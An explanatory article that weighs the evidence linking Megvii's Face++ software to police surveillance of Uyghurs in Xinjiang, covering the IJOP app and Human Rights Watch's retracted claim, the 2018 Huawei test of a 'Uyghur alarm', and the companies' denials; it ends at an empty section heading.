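# Evidence linking Megvii and its Face++ technology to the surveillance of Uyghurs, and Megvii's denials

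## Megvii, Face++ and police surveillance in Xinjiang

Megvii is a Beijing company that makes facial recognition software, much of it under the Face++ brand. Since 2019 researchers, journalists and the US government have linked it to the Chinese authorities' surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people who live mainly in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. The evidence comes from several separate discoveries, including Face++ code in a Xinjiang police app and a 2018 test, run with the telecoms company Huawei, of a "Uyghur alarm". In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to listed organisations. Megvii denies having designed products for the surveillance of Uyghurs.

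### The company and what it sells

KrASIA's *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus* reports that the founders, Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, met as students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They started the company in late 2011. By 2019 its strategic investors included the e-commerce group Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant Financial, the computer maker Lenovo and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, according to the Taipei Times (2019). The founders kept control, holding 16.8 percent of the shares but 70.3 percent of the votes, according to the prospectus for a planned Shanghai listing, summarised in Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Backed AI Unicorn Megvii Gets Go-Ahead for USD930 Million Shanghai IPO*. Megvii withdrew its listing application in November 2024, and Yin now chairs StepFun, a developer of large language models, according to Caixin's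 *In Profile* (2026).

Megvii's *Leader and Practitioner in AI* dates the launch of Face++ as an open cloud platform to October 2012. Developers who want an app to recognise faces add a piece of Megvii's code, and the app then sends images to Megvii's servers and receives the results. Face++ is therefore used in products that Megvii did not make. Dai's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang* describes people across China using it to unlock phones, make payments, and prove their identity at banks, railway stations and airports.

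In 2015 Megvii released its first smart camera for security uses, including police work, and soon afterwards began selling what it calls "city IoT solutions" (IoT stands for internet of things). Government agencies and other clients buy these systems of networked cameras, sensors and other devices to improve public safety and manage traffic. According to AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, mobile phone products fell from 73 percent of Megvii's revenue in 2016 to 18.9 percent in 2018, when city systems accounted for 74 percent. The Star (2019) put the city systems' share at 73 percent for the first half of 2019. These figures are national, with no separate amount for Xinjiang. Caixin (2019) listed Megvii with SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk as suppliers of surveillance technology to Chinese police departments.

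Many people knew Megvii for unlocking their phones, but by the time the allegations began it earned most of its money from public safety and traffic systems. The two lines of business also leave different traces. An outside programmer can put Face++ into an app with little or no contact with Megvii. A city surveillance system needs hardware, installation and a contract, so Megvii or a reseller has to deal with the customer. The name adds to the confusion because Human Rights Watch, the New York advocacy group whose research started the controversy, used "Face++" for both the company and the software.

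### Verification, identification and ethnicity recognition

Face verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a bank compares a customer's face with the photo on their ID card. Face identification searches a database for the person a face belongs to, as some Xinjiang checkpoints do. The corrected web edition of Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes a system that alerts officers to "matched" people, picked out by face, ID card or a phone's identifying number.

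Ethnicity recognition software estimates from an image which ethnic group a face belongs to, without trying to identify the individual. A "Uyghur alarm" sends someone an alert whenever the software estimates that a face is Uyghur.

Police can also use verification and identification against a minority, and they can discriminate without any software. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), cites reports that officers in Xinjiang systematically checked members of ethnic minorities at roadblocks and airports while other travellers went through "green channels". In such cases police discriminate through their choice of whom to stop, where to put cameras, or whose photos to load into the database, and the matching software would work on anybody. Ethnicity recognition, by contrast, outputs a person's ethnic group. A developer has to choose "Uyghur" as a category and make the software tell Uyghur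 faces from others, so the sorting by ethnicity is built in before police use it.

### The campaign in Xinjiang

Xinjiang has nearly 26 million people, of whom about 45 percent are Uyghurs and 42 percent Han Chinese, the country's majority group. The government began its "Strike Hard" campaign there in May 2014, after several years of violence. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, or ICIJ. The government presents its measures as a lawful response to terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. In a 2019 white paper, it said it had arrested 12,995 terrorists and destroyed 1,588 gangs since 2014. It also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016.

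Repression increased sharply from late 2016, soon after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement and religion, and cites estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps. The government calls the camps vocational training centres and says trainees keep their personal freedom. This is hard to reconcile with the operating manual that ICIJ obtained, which requires double-locked dormitory doors and a stay of at least a year. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", but James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who authenticates such documents, found that they fully matched the official templates.

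No serious observer disputes that there were attacks, but who was caught up in the campaign is contested. A 2017 regional regulation lists "irregular beards" and refusing state television as signs of extremism, and OHCHR objected that such signs may reflect only personal choice in religious practice. It concluded that the authorities had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this may amount to crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) uses the term "crimes against humanity" without qualification. The government says that it has closed the training centres. According to the South Asian Herald (2026), OHCHR stands by its findings and still receives reports of arbitrary detention.

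### How the IJOP turns data into detentions

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a Xinjiang police system that combines data about residents and picks out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) gave the first detailed account of it, based on procurement notices, official reports and interviews. The group then obtained the phone app officials use to work with the IJOP and had Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse engineer it. The researchers could read the app's forms, menus and instructions, but they had no password and never saw the central system running.

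The IJOP first collects data from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints send in licence plate and ID card numbers. The system also draws on records of vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal matters. Officials enter much of the rest during home visits, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation. The IJOP links all this to the person's national ID number. One form, which an Urumqi businessman had to fill in during 2017, asked how many times a day he prayed and whether he was a Uyghur, so the police hardly need a camera to learn the ethnicity of residents who have filled in such forms.

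The IJOP then flags people, and much of this flagging seems to follow simple "if a, then b" rules. If someone drives a car registered to another person, for example, the rule is to investigate the driver. The system can check this because drivers must swipe an ID card before filling up at petrol stations. Other rules flag unusual electricity use, a phone the system has lost track of, a stay abroad that lasts "too long", or a relative's new phone number. Most of the behaviour on the app's list is unrelated to ethnicity or religion, and Human Rights Watch believes that the IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang. It is unclear how sophisticated the central system is. Mulvenon described it to ICIJ as machine learning that replaces human judgment. The app's code suggests something simpler, though other parts of the system may use more advanced analysis.

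A flag then reaches an official's phone as an "investigative mission". If a household has used too much electricity, the official asks why and chooses an answer from a menu: new appliances, renovation work, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The official also marks whether the police should look into the case further. Other missions require a search of the person's phone for suspicious software; the app lists 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. When a checkpoint flags someone, the officer there may receive an order to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

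Officials decide on the last step, detention. They are supposed to follow up on a flag the same day and weigh it together with other information, such as the person's "general performance" at study meetings. According to two local work reports, the governing principle is "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A police bulletin in the ICIJ leak reports that the IJOP produced 24,412 names in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people, just under two thirds, to camps and formally arrested another 706. Some of the others had died or could not be found.

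Human Rights Watch (2020) traced how one woman, "Ms. T", came to be held in a camp. She is on a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries", and she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers called the number, her sister answered. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about a tenth of the people on the list, and alleged no act of violence even in those cases. The list is probably the most damaging evidence against the counter-terrorism justification, because it appears to come from the authorities' own records.

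The software does not account for all the detentions. People could be sent to a camp without being flagged, and not everyone who was flagged was detained. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led officers to detain people more or less at random, including drunkards and quarrelsome neighbours. Later, worn out by the workload, the same officers asked leading questions and reported that everything was fine.

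China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, was the main builder of the IJOP and supplied it through a subsidiary in Xinjiang. Another CETC company, Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC), wrote the app. Researchers identified HBFEC from a copyright notice in the program and from a digital certificate that matched one in another HBFEC app. Human Rights Watch noted that CETC wholly owned HBFEC when the app was developed, and that it sold the company in 2017 but kept a stake of nearly 40 percent. Neither company answered Human Rights Watch's letter. Megvii's connection to the IJOP is Face++ code in the app's log-in function. Human Rights Watch later confirmed that this code did not work.

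### Five claims that need different evidence

Accounts of Megvii's role often slide from one of these claims to another:

1. Megvii's code was present in a police system. Anyone who takes the program apart can check this. It shows that the program's author put the code there, and it leaves open whether Megvii knew.
2. The police system used that code. The code would have to work, and the best proof would be a record of requests reaching Megvii's servers.
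3. Megvii built or tested ethnicity recognition. A test report or the software itself could establish this even if no customer ever bought the function.
4. Megvii sold products to police in Xinjiang. Here the evidence is contracts, tenders and company accounts. The goods might be ordinary cameras or face identification, with no ethnic category in them.
5. Police used a Megvii product against Uyghurs. This takes evidence from the place of use, such as an alert log, a case file or an officer's testimony. A sale to Xinjiang police would make such use likely, given whom they were detaining, but police could also have got the product through a reseller.

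## The Face++ code in the Xinjiang police app

The controversy over Megvii began when Human Rights Watch reported on 2 May 2019 that the IJOP police app used Face++ to match people's faces with their ID photos. About a month later, the organization withdrew the claim because it had found that the Face++ code did not work. The app did contain Megvii's code, but there is no good evidence that anyone used the code there.

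### How researchers took the app apart

Maya Wang, Human Rights Watch's senior China researcher, found the app in early 2018 while looking for information about the IJOP. Anyone could download it at the time, she explains in the group's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019). Her copy was version 2.1.2.7762, dated 20 November 2017. A colleague who specialises in information security extracted the program's Chinese text. Wang recognised phrases such as "religious atmosphere" and "package delivery" but could not tell how they were connected. Someone who knew the app later recognised screenshots of it.

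In late November 2018 the security firm Cure53 spent ten days examining the app, paid for by the Open Technology Fund, a US organisation that supports internet freedom. Cure53 describes its method in *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018). The team worked mostly from decompiled code, an approximation of the original source code that software reconstructs from the finished app. They also altered the app so that its screens would open without a log-in, which let Human Rights Watch look through the forms itself. The team did not access the IJOP's server, partly to avoid alerting whoever ran it.

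Cure53 graded its 24 findings by how clearly they pointed to a human rights violation, from "proven" through "evident" and "assumed" to "unclear". Its introduction lists four proven violations, but only three findings have that grade in their headings: the recording of blood type and political views, the checks on electricity use, and the reporting of tools that could help someone make explosives. Cure53 graded a fourth finding, on encrypted messaging apps and software that gets around internet blocks, "evident", another fifteen "assumed" and five "unclear". "Proven" means only that the code and the screen clearly indicate a violation, as Cure53 never saw an official use the app.

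Cure53's 51 pages do not mention Face++ or Megvii. The firm quoted code from the log-in screen, where the Face++ code was later found, but only to show how the app connects to a chat server. Human Rights Watch had begun reverse engineering the app before it hired Cure53, and the two teams constantly discussed their findings on a private Slack channel. The Face++ claim may have come from Human Rights Watch's own staff or from one of those discussions. Outsiders could not check it because the published report reproduces none of the Face++ code.

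A researcher can read an app's code to learn what information its forms collect, what data it sends, and which outside components its developer included. With more work, the researcher can trace whether any other part of the app uses a given component. The code cannot show how often officials used a function, what the central system does with the data, or who signed a contract with whom. It can also mislead, because programmers often leave unused code in a finished product.

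Cure53 had already found one such case in this app. Human Rights Watch had noticed code for looking up books by their ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, and asked whether police were scanning titles against a list of banned works. About five months before publication, Cure53 found nothing in the app that used the code and graded the finding "unclear". The Face++ code needed the same test, but Human Rights Watch either did not run it in time or did not act on the result.

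### Three versions of the claim

In the original PDF, Human Rights Watch stated that the app used Face++ to check faces against ID photos and to compare the pictures on two documents. In a footnote, it added that companies have to buy a licence to use Face++ in an app, citing the Face++ price page. That page is evidence of Megvii's usual terms, but it does not show that the app's developer, HBFEC, or its parent, CETC, bought a licence. The group also recommended that Face++, CETC, HBFEC, the internet company Baidu and the camera maker Hikvision make sure their business did not support the Strike Hard campaign.

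In an interim correction before the June one, Human Rights Watch conceded that the original text "did not precisely convey our analysis at that time", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. This suggests that the researchers had understood the code somewhat better than their write-up indicated. The final correction omits that explanation.

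| Version | Role of Face++ in the app | Megvii's link to the IJOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2 May 2019 | Matches faces with ID photos and compares pictures on two documents | A licence, inferred from the price page |
| Interim note, before the June correction | Code that the developer may have left in without deploying it | No conclusion |
| Corrected web edition, June 2019 | Inoperable code in the log-in function | Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version examined |

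The change from ID checks to the log-in function matters almost as much as the finding that the code did not work. An ID check compares the faces of residents whom officials have stopped or visited, whereas a log-in check would presumably have compared the officials' own faces to confirm that the right person was using the account. If the Face++ code had worked this way, it would have helped run a repressive system but would not have picked out anyone for investigation. The three versions contain no allegation that Face++ sorted people by ethnicity.

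Human Rights Watch corrected the web edition but apparently not the PDF. In July 2025 the PDF on its server still had the original claim, the footnote about the licence and the recommendation to Face++. It also lacked Megvii's denial, although Human Rights Watch says on its *Corrections* page that the report included it. Megvii sent the denial only a day before publication, so Human Rights Watch may have added it to the web edition but not to the PDF.

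### Megvii's denials and the June correction

Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of CETC and HBFEC on 11 February 2019, asking seven questions and requesting answers by 4 March. None of the questions concerned facial recognition, and the appendix contains no similar letter to Megvii. On 1 May, Megvii told Human Rights Watch that it had no relationship with the IJOP. It told Bloomberg that it did not know why its technology was in the app and that it had no access to the IJOP or the national ID database. It also complained that Human Rights Watch had not shown it the full report before publication. The complaint seems fair, since Megvii provided evidence about the code less than four weeks after its first denial, and a detailed question in February might have prevented the error.

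In mid-May, Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, told the South China Morning Post that technology was "definitely not to blame" for what was happening in Xinjiang and that someone should be responsible, but he did not say who. The company also said, much more broadly, that its products "are not designed or customised to target or label ethnic groups". The police app is not evidence for or against this statement, because the Face++ code in it had nothing to do with ethnicity.

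Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch again on 27 May through the Brunswick Group, a public relations firm. The code in the app contained a Face++ account, which identifies the developer to Megvii's servers, so Megvii could look for it in its access logs. Megvii reported that nobody had ever actively used the account. Human Rights Watch then examined the code again, found it inoperable and corrected the report. Dai dates the correction to a Tuesday, which was probably 4 June.

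Human Rights Watch did its own check and found that the code could not run. It has not explained how it tested the code or what was wrong with it, so outsiders have to trust the result. They have good reason to, because the group was admitting a mistake in a widely reported investigation, and the admission helped a company it had criticised.

The claim that nobody actively used the account comes from Megvii's analysis of its own logs, according to Human Rights Watch, which does not mention having seen the logs itself. Megvii had an obvious interest in the answer because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and press reports had named it as a possible target of US sanctions. A programmer could also have sent a few test requests without "actively" using the account. Still, the claim is consistent with the finding that the code could not run, since it would then have sent no requests.

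The logs would provide more evidence than the test of the code did if someone outside Megvii could verify them. Human Rights Watch examined only one version of the app, whereas the logs should show any use of that account, including by earlier versions in which the code may have worked. They would not reveal a second account under another name.

### What the correction leaves open

After the correction, Human Rights Watch still said the app had a face-matching function that could check a face against an ID photo or compare two documents. It no longer attributed the function to Face++, and it named no other supplier.

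It may be impossible to tell from the app who supplied the face-matching software. On one screen that Cure53 examined, the app downloads a person's details from the server, including an ID photo, a second photo and a "similarity" value. This looks like the result of a comparison that the central system had already made. If so, the face-matching software was on the server, which the researchers did not examine, and could have come from Megvii or any of its competitors. The evidence is better for Hikvision, which belongs to CETC, because Human Rights Watch cites a 2017 contract for it to supply equipment to the IJOP. Human Rights Watch cites no such contract for Megvii.

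The correction also applies to only one version of one app. According to the source code, the first version came out in December 2016, eleven months before the one Human Rights Watch obtained. Officials in Xinjiang used at least two other apps to gather personal data, one for home visits and one for migrant workers, and local government reports say both fed data into the IJOP. Human Rights Watch did not have access to either. The correction is therefore not a finding about the whole IJOP, though these gaps are not evidence that Face++ was used elsewhere in the system.

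Nobody has explained how the code got into the app. In the first days of the controversy, Megvii acknowledged a contract with CETC for a Face++ licence, according to Bloomberg's original story, which the Macau Daily Times reprinted. Megvii said the licence was for e-government services, such as paying bills or unlocking a mobile device. HBFEC was a CETC company at the time, so the code could have passed from one CETC project to another without Megvii's knowledge.

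Bloomberg later replaced the sentence about the CETC contract with a statement that Megvii had granted no licences related to the IJOP app. The copy that TechCentral published on 6 June has the new wording and doesn't explain the change. Both statements can be true, since a licence for paying bills is not a licence for a police app. But the revised story omits Megvii's acknowledgement that it had done business with the parent of the app's developer.

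HBFEC did not need the CETC licence to obtain the code. Human Rights Watch described Face++ in its interim note as a publicly accessible platform, so a programmer might have opened an account to try out face log-in for officials, then dropped the idea. This is perhaps the simplest explanation for code that sits in the log-in function and does not work, but there is no direct evidence for it. HBFEC could presumably explain why the code is there, and Megvii might be able to as well, because it found the account in its records. Human Rights Watch does not mention who opened the account or when in its summary of Megvii's message.

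### "Cleared" and "exonerated"

The headline of Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* is accurate, but the article attributes to Human Rights Watch the finding that the code was never actively used. Dai goes a little further and says the group confirmed it. Both present a company's account of its own logs as the conclusion of an independent investigator.

Other outlets stated the correction more broadly than Human Rights Watch had. The ABC News story *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019) added a note that Human Rights Watch now saw "no evidence" that the app had deployed Megvii technology. That fairly described the evidence, but the group had not put it that way and had limited its conclusion to the version it examined. Biometric Update's *Megvii cleared of supplying biometrics for Chinese surveillance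 app* opens by stating that Face++ was not used in the IJOP, which extends a finding about a phone app to the central system behind it. The article later quotes Human Rights Watch's more cautious wording.

The trade press went furthest in presenting Human Rights Watch's retraction as an exoneration of Megvii. Mobile ID World published *Megvii Exonerated by Human Rights Watch in Biometrics Controversy* on 11 June 2019. ID Tech Wire's *Human Rights Watch Clears Megvii in Investigation of Biometric Surveillance App* opens by saying that Megvii was exonerated in an investigation into human rights violations in China. Human Rights Watch had examined an app, made a specific claim about one component and then retracted it, but had not investigated Megvii's conduct in general. Megvii's other work for the police was never disputed. The South China Morning Post reported that the company's technology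 had helped the Ministry of Public Security arrest more than 5,000 fugitives since 2016.

Human Rights Watch removed Face++ from its recommendations to companies, but added that the recommendations still applied to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang. This wording does not accuse Megvii of operating there, but it does not clear the company either. Baidu stayed on the list. According to the source code, the app used Baidu's maps to plan routes for police.

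Not every outlet updated its coverage after the correction. The South China Morning Post's *Why one of China's largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban* (2019) carries a 17 June note explaining that the editors had extensively reworked the story, but the Macau Daily Times reprint still states that the app uses Face++. Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system*, from May 2019, was still online in 2026 with an opening that identified Face++ as a supplier to the app. These are old articles rather than new repetitions of the claim, but anyone who searches for Megvii and the IJOP can find them alongside the headlines that declare the company cleared.

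When the correction appeared, the Trump administration was reportedly considering export restrictions on Megvii and four other Chinese companies. Biometric Update suggested that the correction might weaken the case for sanctions. The Commerce Department still added Megvii to the Entity List four months later.

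## The 2018 Huawei–Megvii test of a "Uyghur alarm"

On 8 December 2020, fourteen months after Megvii was added to the Entity List, IPVM and The Washington Post reported that Megvii's software had passed a Huawei test of its ability to generate "Uyghur alarms". Their evidence was a test report signed by Huawei representatives. Unlike the Face++ code in the police app, the report concerns ethnicity directly. It is the best evidence that Megvii had working ethnicity recognition software, but it is not evidence that police ever used the software.

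### The document

"Huawei Video Cloud Solution and Megvii Dynamic Face Recognition Interoperability Test Report" is dated 8 January 2018, according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). The report carries a notice forbidding circulation without permission, but Huawei had put it on its European website, where IPVM found it through a Google search. Huawei deleted the file soon after IPVM asked for comment.

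IPVM is an unusual source for this story. John Honovich founded it in 2008 after some unhappy years in the surveillance industry, and its staff test cameras in a warehouse in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. It takes no advertising or money from manufacturers (McLaughlin, 2022, *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State*). It isn't neutral about Xinjiang, and Honovich doesn't want it to be. Anonymous critics accuse him of using the site against companies he dislikes, and Hikvision has asked US congressional ethics officials to investigate IPVM over lobbying rules.

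This matters less because the story doesn't depend on IPVM's word. The file was on Huawei's website, and both companies acknowledged to The Washington Post that it was real, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities*. A CNBC story in The Standard says only that neither company denied it.

### From camera image to alert

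Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and its FusionSphere cloud platform. Megvii supplied "dynamic" face recognition software, which works on people moving through a video rather than on posed photos. The system ran on Tesla P4 cards, processors from the US chipmaker NVIDIA that speed up neural network calculations. IPVM notes that anyone could buy these cards and that it is unknown whether NVIDIA knew of this use. NVIDIA knew that Huawei used its cards in video products, because it had said on its blog in September 2017 that the cards made one of those products 22 times faster.

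A camera films passers-by and sends the video to the servers. Megvii's software finds the faces and estimates each person's age, sex and ethnicity. If the estimate is "Uyghur", the software generates an alarm and passes it to Huawei's system, where "monitors (e.g., police)" can review it and respond, as Honovich explained to CNBC. Biometric Update reports that an operator can also call up the ten seconds of video before the detection and the ten seconds after.

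Someone with no police record would set off the alarm as easily as a wanted suspect. To learn the person's name, the operator would also have to run face identification or send an officer to check their ID.

Some of this account is inference. Honovich was explaining how the function could work, and the passages IPVM quotes do not specify who would receive the alerts. Police are the obvious candidates. Newshub's *Huawei tests facial recognition system to track ethnic minorities, send 'Uighur alerts'* (2020) cites The Washington Post as writing that an alarm could "potentially" flag someone to them. Newshub also called the document the first sign that Huawei might be building such software itself, which obscures the companies' separate roles, because the recognition software in this test was Megvii's.

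### Two passes

Huawei listed dozens of "basic functions of Megvii's facial recognition system" that it had "verified". One was the Uyghur alarm, which it marked "passed". In a separate box, Huawei recorded that the software had also passed a test of its ability to determine "ethnicity" as part of "face attribute analysis". The BBC's *Huawei* describes a separate box "added to Megvii's software", as if it were a piece of equipment, which seems to be a misreading.

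Face attribute analysis estimates the ethnicity, age and sex of every face. On its own, this could pass for a general demographic feature, and IPVM does not mention which ethnic groups the software could tell apart. The alarm is much harder to explain innocently, because someone had to pick one minority and decide that detecting its members should trigger an alert.

An interoperability test checks only whether one company's software works on another company's equipment. To pass, the alarm presumably had to go off and show up in Huawei's system, which the testers could have done with a few photographs. The result is therefore good evidence that the function existed and ran, but almost no evidence of its accuracy.

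The function's existence is significant because face recognition does not automatically include ethnicity recognition. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, explains that vendors often market ethnicity recognition as an extension of face recognition, but developers have to build it separately. They need thousands of Uyghur faces selected by hand, which Healy thinks probably takes thousands of hours. Healy, who works for IPVM, was describing the industry rather than Megvii's laboratories, and Megvii could have bought the data or the finished software. Even so, it seems unlikely that a company would end up with a Uyghur alarm by accident.

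Police demand probably explains why Huawei counted the alarm as a basic function. In December 2017, a few weeks before the date on the test report, IPVM found a draft Ministry of Public Security standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. Its functions included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published that draft, but Healy cites a similar national standard from the same year that includes "ethnicity" without naming any group. These features are officially "recommended", though a supplier of the standards advised treating them as mandatory.

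Healy also quotes tenders for public surveillance projects in Yulin in Guangxi, Suqian in Jiangsu, and Gansu province, all outside Xinjiang, that specified software to pick out Uyghurs. In the BBC's *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*, Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch similarly said that companies selling video surveillance to Chinese police have to meet police requirements, which include detecting ethnicity. None of this ties Megvii's alarm to a particular standard or tender, but it suggests the alarm was an ordinary product feature for that market.

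### No customer, no location, no error rates

IPVM notes that the test report does not mention where the software was in use. The excerpts IPVM published name no customer and give no error rates. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition product with a note that the two companies had completed an interoperability test. ID Tech Wire counts three joint surveillance systems that the companies later put on sale. Neither outlet could establish whether any of these was the tested system or included the alarm.

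Huawei had customers who might have wanted the alarm. IPVM quotes a finding by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, that Huawei works directly with the police in Xinjiang "on a range of projects". That makes a sale plausible, but there is no record of one.

The missing error rates matter because most alerts for a small minority can be wrong even if the software seems accurate. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people walk past a camera in an eastern Chinese city, and 100 of them are Uyghur. The software flags 90 percent of the Uyghurs and 2 percent of everyone else. It produces 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones (2 percent of 99,900), so only about 4 percent of its alerts are correct. For at least half of the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one in every 1,100 non-Uyghurs.

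The result is very different if the same software runs in a place where 45 percent of passers-by are Uyghur, the same share as in Xinjiang's population.

| Hypothetical camera, 100,000 passers-by | City with few Uyghurs | Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur passers-by | 100 | 45,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 40,500 |
| False alerts | 1,998 | 1,100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | About 4% | About 97% |

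In Xinjiang, the alarm would go off for more than four in ten passers-by, so the alerts would be nearly useless even though nearly all of them would be correct. False alerts there would probably be more common than the table shows, since software may be less accurate at distinguishing Uyghurs from Kazakhs than from Han Chinese. An alarm for Uyghurs is more useful to police where few Uyghurs live, which fits the tenders from Guangxi and Jiangsu, but most of the alerts in those places would be wrong.

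Few real accuracy figures are available. IPVM found that Hikvision once advertised a camera as able to distinguish Uyghurs from Han Chinese, and to spot glasses and beards, with an accuracy of "no less than 90%". This sales claim does not separate the Uyghurs a camera misses from the other people it wrongly flags. If the figure meant that the camera misclassified 10 percent of non-Uyghurs, fewer than 1 percent of the alerts in the hypothetical eastern city would be correct. Honovich told CNBC that he doubted the accuracy of ethnicity recognition even in perfect conditions, and street cameras face bad light, odd angles and long distances.

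An inaccurate alarm could still do harm. In the eastern city, it would give police a reason to stop about 2,000 people because software had flagged them as looking Uyghur. An accurate alarm would spare most of them but still single out the 90 Uyghurs, even if they had done nothing wrong. Clare Garvie, a privacy researcher at Georgetown Law, told The Washington Post that ethnic classification tools have no positive application.

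### Huawei's changing explanation

Huawei first told IPVM that the document "is simply a test and it has not seen real-world application". It said it supplied only general-purpose products for such tests and did not provide custom algorithms. The document supports Huawei's account of who supplied what, since the recognition software came from Megvii. But it also lists the Uyghur alarm by name as a function that Huawei had verified, so the people who signed it almost certainly knew what the equipment was running.

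The claim that nobody used the system is harder to assess. IPVM asked Huawei how it could be certain and reported no answer. The Business Post's *Huawei executive says he has "no idea" about links to Uighur detention* reports Huawei's position that it does not know how buyers use its general-purpose products. If so, Huawei cannot easily rule out that one of them ran Megvii's alarm on its servers. It might know that it never sold the tested combination itself, but that would be a narrower claim.

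Over the following week the explanation changed. Vice's *Senior Huawei Executive Resigns Over Muslim-Tracking Technology* reports that Huawei told the BBC the language in the document was "completely unacceptable". This is an odd complaint about a test result. An offensive phrase can be a drafting mistake, but unless the entry was false, "passed" means somebody tried the function and it worked.

The Washington Post then reported in a second article that Huawei had worked with four other companies on products advertised as able to track ethnicity. On 15 December, IPVM posted a longer statement from Huawei: "We do not develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group". This denial does not cover testing such systems, which Huawei had done with Megvii. The statement also omitted Huawei's earlier claim that the system had seen no real-world use. A month later, IPVM found that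 a 2018 Huawei patent application listed "Uighur" as a category of race, and Huawei again said the wording should not have been there.

In the same statement, Huawei said it was investigating the issues The Washington Post had raised. It does not appear to have published any findings. IPVM asked to be kept informed, and its article, last updated in October 2021, mentions no result.

The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei over the story. Tommy Zwicky, vice president of communications at Huawei Denmark, resigned and told Vice that he had "left because of how the Uighur case was handled".

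### "Purely slander"

The Chinese foreign ministry rejected IPVM's report more bluntly than either company did, calling it "purely slander" in a fax to CNBC. The ministry said facial recognition in public places was a lawful way to prevent crime, also common in Europe and America, and that the measures were "not targeting any particular ethnic groups".

The charge of slander is weak, because Huawei had already conceded that the test took place. The statement about targeting concerns how the authorities use facial recognition, which the test report does not cover. The tenders Healy quotes are better evidence against the ministry, because in them Chinese authorities asked for software that could pick out Uyghurs.

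### Can Megvii's denial be true?

Megvii replied that its solutions "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the document on the record. It had used almost the same words in May 2019 about the police app, but this document named an ethnic group in one of Megvii's own functions.

"Customized" is the easiest word in Megvii's denial to defend. Huawei listed the alarm among the basic functions, which suggests that Megvii had not made it specially for one client. That supports the denial but makes the facts worse, because a standard feature is available to every customer. Megvii's denial of "designed to target" may also be literally true if "solution" means the whole product, since a system with dozens of functions has many purposes.

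The word "label" is much harder to defend. Software that outputs a person's ethnicity labels that person, and Huawei recorded that Megvii's software could do this. Megvii might have removed the function between January 2018 and December 2020, or the test might have involved a prototype that it never sold. Another company might have supplied the ethnicity software, or Huawei's testers might have ticked a box without trying the function. Megvii could reasonably have given IPVM any of these explanations, but it offered none of them publicly.

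Megvii's account of its ethical oversight was also questionable. The prospectus for its failed 2019 share offering listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee, but he told IPVM that he had never joined. He was invited in mid-2019 and declined later that year, so Megvii may have listed him prematurely rather than invented the appointment.

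In January 2021, when the BBC asked about a patent application that mentioned Uyghurs, Megvii said that it "has not developed and will not develop or sell racial- or ethnic-labelling solutions". This is much harder to reconcile with the test than what it had said before. The statement covers past development, so it would not be true merely because a function had been deleted or a prototype had never been sold. It could still be true if the ethnicity software came from another company, if Huawei's record is wrong, or if Megvii does not count a function inside a larger product as a "solution".

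Megvii also admitted to the BBC that it had "lacked appropriate control of our marketing, sales, and operations materials". It may have been hinting that its paperwork described features its software did not have. That could explain a careless brochure or patent application, but not the test report, in which another company recorded that the feature worked.

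## The press reports, patent application, Xinjiang sales and US sanctions

There were public signs that Megvii had worked on ethnicity recognition before the Huawei test report came out. On 14 April 2019, almost 20 months before IPVM published that document, The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using facial recognition to track Uyghurs across the country and named Megvii among the companies involved. Later, the US government imposed sanctions on Megvii, IPVM found a patent application that listed Uyghurs as a category, and Megvii disclosed that it had earned money in Xinjiang.

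### The New York Times report

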